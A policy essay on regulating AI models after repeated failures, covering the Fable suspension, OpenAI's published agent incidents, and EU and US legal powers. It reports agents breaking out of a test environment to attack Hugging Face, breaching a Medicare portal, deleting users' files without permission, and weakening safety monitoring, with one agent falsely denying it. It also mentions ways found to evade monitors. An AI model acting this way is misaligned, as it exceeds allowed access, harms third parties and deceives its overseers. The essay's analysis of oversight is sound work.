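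Secrecy also makes it impossible to rule out a grudge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge held that this was illegal punishment for criticising the government. That case involved a different department and a different law, so it doesn't show that Commerce acted from the same motive. But Lutnick's explanation in September of why he now trusted Anthropic did nothing to ease that suspicion. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," he said, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). If there had been a published test, he could have said that Anthropic had passed it.

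### When one failure is enough

A single failure can justify a short suspension if the possible harm is severe, waiting would be dangerous and the suspension would prevent the harm. The FDA suspended the vaccine Ixchiq based on few cases, but it could firmly link one death to the vaccine. No one has publicly reported any harm from Fable, so the argument for suspending it depended on what the model might do next.

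On 12 June that argument probably justified a pause of a few days. Fable was new, its underlying model was powerful, and officials could not yet know how far the technique went. But the argument weakened with each day that passed, because officials could have tested it within hours by running the same tasks on several rival models. Unless the government's private assessment found something much worse than Anthropic and Moussouris describe, there was little reason to keep Fable offline until the end of the month.

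A narrower order might also have worked. Commerce could have asked Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model for two weeks and leave Fable available for everything else. This would have relied on a classifier to identify those requests, and a classifier had just failed. But Anthropic could have set it to err heavily on the side of refusing during those two weeks, which would have been much less disruptive than a shutdown.

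Even if officials have good reason to keep a hacking technique secret, they can show the evidence to a few of the company's staff with security clearance and give the public a summary. Just Security suggests that Commerce should have explained the threat, the steps that would remove it, and whether other models might face the same treatment. Mayer Brown adds that BIS could publish a general control with technical thresholds, so every developer would know what worries the government.

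A time limit would matter even more than the reasons. A law could require the authority to hand over its evidence within 48 hours, and end the suspension after 14 days unless an official who had no part in the first decision renewed it in writing. For Fable, that deadline would have fallen on 26 June, and Commerce would have had to justify the suspension or end it. Instead, Commerce reopened Mythos that day to organisations it chose and kept Fable suspended. Before renewing a suspension, the authority should also have to run the same test on competing models. If they fail too, it should restrict them as well or explain why it is restricting only one company.

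## AI laws and bills applied to OpenAI's agent incidents

The Commerce Department suspended Fable over one reported failure. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. Yet no authority appears to have restricted its agents in response. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, often with internet access. American, Australian and European lawmakers have been working on rules that could cover such failures, but few of those rules deal with recurring faults.

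### What the agents did

Most of the cases date from May or June 2026. In the best-known case, in July, models OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the attack in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

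Outsiders noticed some of the other activity before OpenAI gave details of it. On 9 September Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed that agents had requested one campus news page tens of thousands of times. The agents had also left a user's access key in a log that anyone could read.

OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, records that several developers also complained that GPT-5.6, a released model, had deleted their files and databases without permission. According to ABC News, on 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

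The breach in Australia is the best documented from the victim's side, because the government had to give parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from one health agency and failed. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. The dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

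| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing "billions" of past test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness |
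| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

Stone (2026) calculates in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to report it. These delays need different remedies, because better monitoring would shorten the first, but the second was a choice about when to send an email. The Australian government then added a nine-day delay of its own.

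### One pattern or several

How many failures this record contains depends on the counting rule, and the older fields would give very different answers.

| Rule | Result for OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Count every event, as the FDA does with tobacco sales | At least 19 |
| Count the developer's decisions, as California does with doctors | One decision to run powerful agents with too little monitoring, and a second if managers ignored warnings about it |
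| Count failures after a repair, as with Waymo | Very few, because most cases happened before OpenAI had found any of them |
| Calculate a failure rate, as Britain does with doctors | Unknown |

The second row depends on whether managers knew. Stone cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees who complained, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. If the report is right, OpenAI behaved like the doctor who stuck with the first diagnosis when the patient came back short of breath.

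An October report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, provides independent evidence of a common cause. It covers the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents. Two outside researchers tested the system for three weeks and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs, the training runs in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

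The break-ins at outside websites therefore look like one pattern of weak control by OpenAI over its internal agents. The deleted files probably belong in a separate case, since those customers were using a released product with different safeguards. The two cases of weakened monitoring could be the most serious evidence. If they happened after OpenAI tightened its controls, they would suggest that the tighter controls had failed, though OpenAI says the agents may only have been too persistent.

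A failure rate depends on which runs and actions are counted. If OpenAI searched two billion runs and found 19 cases, the rate is about one in 105 million. But an agent can't break into a website without internet access, so runs without it shouldn't count. If only one run in 1,000 had internet access, the rate would be about one in 105,000. A single case may also include thousands of separate actions. OpenAI could supply the right figures from its logs, and an authority should ask for them before judging whether 19 cases is a lot.

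The authority would also have to estimate how many incidents OpenAI missed. It could do this by comparing the company's list with one that outsiders compile independently. Suppose outsiders find ten incidents, and five of them are among OpenAI's 19. This suggests that OpenAI found about half of all incidents, so the true total is about 38. The estimate will probably be too low, because both sides find conspicuous incidents most easily, but it lets the authority check the company's count without relying on the company's word.

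### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act is already in force and provides two ways to have an AI product or model withdrawn. Article 79 covers AI systems, meaning finished products. A national authority evaluates a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Articles 92 and 93 cover general-purpose models, the large models on which products like ChatGPT run. The European Commission's AI Office can test such a model, and the Commission can then ask the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A company that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

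The table compares these powers with the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced it in the US Congress in July 2026. The Act's details come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Trahan's office.

| | EU, Article 79 (systems) | EU, Articles 92 and 93 (models) | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A risk to health, safety or rights, and a breach of the Act | A breach of the developer's duties, or a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | An imminent catastrophic risk |
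| Definition of repeated failure | None | None | None |
| Burden of proof | On the authority, which must state its grounds | On the Commission | On the commerce secretary |
| Interim power | A provisional ban, restriction or recall | None in these articles | A provisional order for up to 45 days |
| Chance to repair | Up to 15 working days | Talks with the AI Office, which can end in binding commitments | Notice and time to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent |
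| Appeal | National courts | EU courts | A fast hearing at the agency, then federal court |
| Exit test | Compliance with the Act | Whatever the Commission accepts | Conditions stated in the order |

Apart from a few outright bans, such as the one on nudification, the EU's powers depend on how dangerous a product is and whether its maker has met its duties. A developer that has failed three times to fix a fault faces the same test as one that has just discovered it, although the history would influence officials.

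Article 79 of the AI Act would be nearly useless against OpenAI's agent incidents. The Act generally does not cover research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market, and the agent that breached Medicare was internal. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which would give a national authority the most to check, do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Articles 92 and 93 are more promising. If OpenAI sells the same or closely related models in Europe, their behaviour in tests is evidence about what the released versions might do. Nineteen published cases and the independent reports on Hugging Face seem enough for the AI Office to open an evaluation and demand access. They are probably not enough for a withdrawal, because the released models have safeguards that the Medicare agent lacked. The evaluation would have to show whether those safeguards work.

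### The FRONTIER Act

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The act would therefore cover agents in a laboratory, which a law about products might not. Each final order would last up to 90 days, and the secretary would need fresh findings to renew it. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been in force, that rule could have stopped the Commerce Department from using an export law against Fable, though the department's lawyers might have argued that foreign spying was a different kind of risk.

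The trigger requires a risk of an incident that would kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, or do at least $1 billion in property damage. None of OpenAI's published cases came close to that. The secretary could argue that a future case might cause that much harm, but would have to show that the danger was present or impending.

The harm must also come from a single incident. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy think tank FPF, points out that the state laws on frontier AI have this limit but a June draft of the legislation did not. The July bill restored it. So if an agent broke into 1,000 companies and did $2 million of damage at each, in separate incidents, the $2 billion total would not count as a catastrophe. A law meant to catch repeated failures should count their combined harm.

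Repeated incidents matter even if each one does little damage. If every break-in by an agent had a one in 1,000 chance of turning into a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 2% after 19 break-ins and about 63% after 1,000. The bill defines catastrophic risk as "foreseeable" and "material" without giving a probability, so the secretary could use the number of incidents as evidence, but nothing requires anyone to consider it.

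The parts of the bill about evidence would help more. They would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe one has happened (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). For the Medicare breach, that period would have ended in mid-August, almost four weeks before OpenAI's email. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier, which would have access to unredacted records and report to the government at least every six months.

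Even this bill would require a report only if the breach counted as a "loss of control", because the other kinds of incident it covers involve stolen model weights, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer. The report would also go confidentially to an American official, with only anonymised totals published each year, so Services Australia might still have waited months to learn of the breach. A law that requires developers to report incidents should also require them to tell the victims.

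Existing American laws require even less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States "wouldn't actually cover these events". California's law, for example, covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version would still let the government block dangerous models. It sets no binding federal safety standards and no longer overrides stronger state laws.

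### Licences, evaluators and court orders

The other American proposals differ mainly in who has to prove what. None was law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main power | Probable result on OpenAI's record |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The government must approve a model before its release | OpenAI would have to explain the cases to get its next model approved |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The government tests models, sets standards and can block those that fail | Officials could limit internal agents, once the standards existed |
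| "Kill switch" bill | An emergency order to shut down or limit a model, including after a loss of control | The government would have had a good case in July |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court can block a model | The government would probably lose |
| Amodei's plan | The government can block risky training | It depends on what counts as risky |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). It would create a full licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise the informal approvals that developers already seek from the Trump administration. As with other licences, the applicant would carry the burden of proof, so OpenAI would have to show that its next model was safe despite the 19 cases. But a licence for releasing models is a poor way to control agents used only inside the laboratory. Schiff seems aware of this problem.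 In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he favoured placing independent monitors inside the companies.

The SAFE AI Act fits OpenAI's agent incidents best. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Officials could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would address what went wrong at OpenAI much more directly than banning a whole model. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so the owner of a breached website might recover its costs without proving repeated failures.

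The bill's emergency power would take effect almost immediately. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), it would cover models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This is a lower bar than catastrophe. Most of the other measures would start 18 months later. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028, about two years after the attack on Hugging Face.

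The kill switch bill, which Roll Call (2026) described in July, has the most suitable trigger for a short emergency order. It would let the Department of Homeland Security act after a loss of control without predicting how many people might die, and a company that ignored a shutdown order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Models that have broken out of a test and attacked another company are clearly out of control. But the trigger would be too broad for a long suspension, because an agent that sends one unwanted email is also out of control in a small way.

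Under Anthropic's bill, the government would have to prove much more. The confidential draft, which Politico published in October, would let the government block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from an official with a grudge. But in OpenAI's case, the government would have to persuade the judge that a catastrophe was close when nobody had been hurt, using evidence that OpenAI mostly holds. Anthropic would also let evaluators work without a licence, which would weaken the evidence the government could bring to court.

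Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further the next month in a personal plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and it would let the government block risky training. It would also make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would have given OpenAI time to search its logs before relying on the agents for more work, but would not have shortened the month between OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach and its email.

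### What developers promise to withdraw

Developers have their own rules about when to stop offering a model. After the attack on Hugging Face, safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI might already have broken its own rules (Nolan, 2026).

These frameworks cover releasing a model in much more detail than withdrawing one. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the most explicit about withdrawal. If the company could not provide the safeguards a model's abilities required, or adequate temporary ones, it would "de-deploy" the model and replace it with a weaker one until it could. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 concentrates on the safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

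The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed, commits signatories to take appropriate measures if a model's systemic risks become unacceptable. These measures can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Each company decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it must write down its criteria.

These promises depend on what a model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough, not on repeated failure. The company that misjudged the safeguards usually makes that assessment. A developer could easily add a promise that an outsider could check, such as switching off a capability if the same serious fault came back after two attempted repairs, and restoring it only after an independent test.

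OpenAI paused some work with its most capable models in September while it validated its controls, and it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour. Stone gives it some credit for both. But the company chose the scope of the pause and can decide when it ends, as Waymo did after its failures in May. Outside scrutiny may soon increase, since a White House body called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

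### Australia's response

Australia could not have solved this problem by revoking a permission. The agent was running inside OpenAI, which needs no Australian licence to test its models. Blocking ChatGPT in Australia would have punished millions of users for something ChatGPT didn't do.

Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman that the company had taken "way too long" to report the breach. Albanese also called the use of a public inbox unacceptable, according to Kobie (2026), *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. The government set up a taskforce and commissioned a quick review of its own arrangements.

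The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate but called the company's later cooperation constructive. It also criticised the government's procedures, which work well for attacks by malicious hackers but were not designed for a novel incident like this one. Officials didn't consider the incident's wider implications early enough because nobody was sure how new it was, and an authority that can't recognise a new kind of failure is unlikely to notice when it happens again.

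On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One of them asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reports with a deadline, though The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presented mandatory reporting as settled. The reports would cover misaligned behaviour as well as break-ins, so a developer might have to report an agent that tried to get into a system and failed. That would give a regulator warning of a pattern before the first serious harm.

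The Australian government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Its AI safety legislation is due in 2027.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government will also look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has one for foreign bribery. If someone working for a company pays a bribe for its benefit, the company is guilty unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar offence for AI would avoid the question of what an agent intended and require the developer to produce evidence about its own monitoring. It could be harsh on a small developer that had not foreseen the failure, so the government would need to explain in advance what adequate procedures are.

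The review recommends that Australia demand much more from AI companies, but also that the government keep encouraging them to set up research and training there to gain leverage. These recommendations are in tension because, although a company with a large Australian office has more to lose from bad behaviour, a government that wants the company's investment also risks more in a dispute with it.

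### Whether self-reports should count

OpenAI found and published most of these cases itself. If an authority revoked permissions because of them, OpenAI's review of billions of runs would have counted against it, while a company that never searched would have no failures on record. Other developers might then stop looking for failures or stop writing them down.

A rough calculation shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose that reporting a failure leads to a restriction that costs the developer $200 million, and that hiding it carries a 10% chance of discovery a year later. At the July FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, the penalty for a year's silence would be about $362 million. The expected cost of hiding the failure is therefore about $36 million, far less than the cost of reporting it. For penalties alone to make reporting less expensive than hiding, they would have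 to exceed $2 billion.

Protecting the developer that reports is much easier. If a prompt report led only to an inspection costing $5 million, reporting a failure would cost less than hiding it, even with the bill's existing penalties. American aviation has protected pilots who report their own violations for decades. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the aviation regulator learns of it another way and records a violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot loses it if the regulator has found another violation in the previous five years.

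That last condition suits AI well, because it protects a developer that is candid about a first failure without excusing a long series of them. But a pilot's mistake is usually over by the time it is reported, whereas a faulty agent may still be running. An authority should therefore protect a developer from punishment for what it reports, but still be able to restrict a capability that remains dangerous. Otherwise a company could avoid restrictions by repeatedly reporting its failures.

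The restriction should cover only what the fault affects and end when the repair passes a test, so that an honest developer can expect it to be short and predictable. A developer that hides a failure should face a heavy penalty and a wider restriction, as Cruise did. Under this approach, OpenAI would not be punished for discovering the Medicare breach, but it could be punished for waiting 30 days afterwards.

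The authority should also require every large developer to search its records in the same way. According to the Australian review, Anthropic has disclosed comparable incidents, so OpenAI's long list may partly reflect a more thorough search. If all developers searched equally thoroughly, a long list would be stronger evidence of frequent failures.

### Whether governments should be able to block models

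In May 2026, before most of OpenAI's cases were known, Daniel Lyons, a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, argued against government approval in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026). He argues that regulators can measure a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed, but an AI model can behave in almost endless ways, and its own developers can't predict all its failures. He therefore thinks an official certificate would give people false confidence. He also thinks the cost of approval would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. He prefers to rely on companies' own incentives and on lawsuits over actual harm.

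The point about competition is a good one, and the FRONTIER Act partly addresses it by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI. The point about prediction is also right, but it is a reason to oppose approval in advance and gives little reason to oppose acting on failures that have already happened. If nobody can tell beforehand whether a model is safe, its record in use matters more. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* accepts that testers can't say when they have tested a model enough, and concludes that the government needs continuous outside checks.

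The agent incidents count against the idea that companies will police themselves. Lyons cites Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Mythos. That decision was responsible, but OpenAI, with similar incentives, failed to notice a break-in at a government website for 54 days. Lawsuits might help, but a victim can't sue over an intrusion it doesn't know about, and the developer holds most of the evidence about how it happened. Services Australia had never agreed to deal with OpenAI's agent, so it could not protect itself by choosing a safer supplier.

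A stronger objection is that governments might misuse the power. The Fable suspension showed that an official can shut down a product worldwide without publishing any evidence, and someone who wanted to punish a critic could do more damage with a larger power. That risk is a good reason to require written findings, a time limit and a quick hearing, all of which the July FRONTIER Act includes. The case for withholding the power entirely is weaker, because officials who lack a proper one may stretch an unsuitable law instead, as Commerce probably did.

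Blocking a whole model would rarely be the right response to a record like OpenAI's, although most of the debate is about doing that. Its failures involved unsupervised internet access for agents in training and testing. An authority could suspend that access without restricting ChatGPT or most of OpenAI's research. Under the earlier formula, fairly weak proof would be enough for such a limited measure, because OpenAI could restore the access within hours if the order was a mistake.

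The exit test could also be simple. Outside testers could secretly plant 300 attempts by agents to break the rules and count how many OpenAI's monitors caught. If the monitors caught all 300, the rule of three would suggest that they miss fewer than 1% of similar attempts. The testers would have to vary the attempts and repeat the test with each major model, because METR's researchers found gaps by trying things that OpenAI had not thought of.
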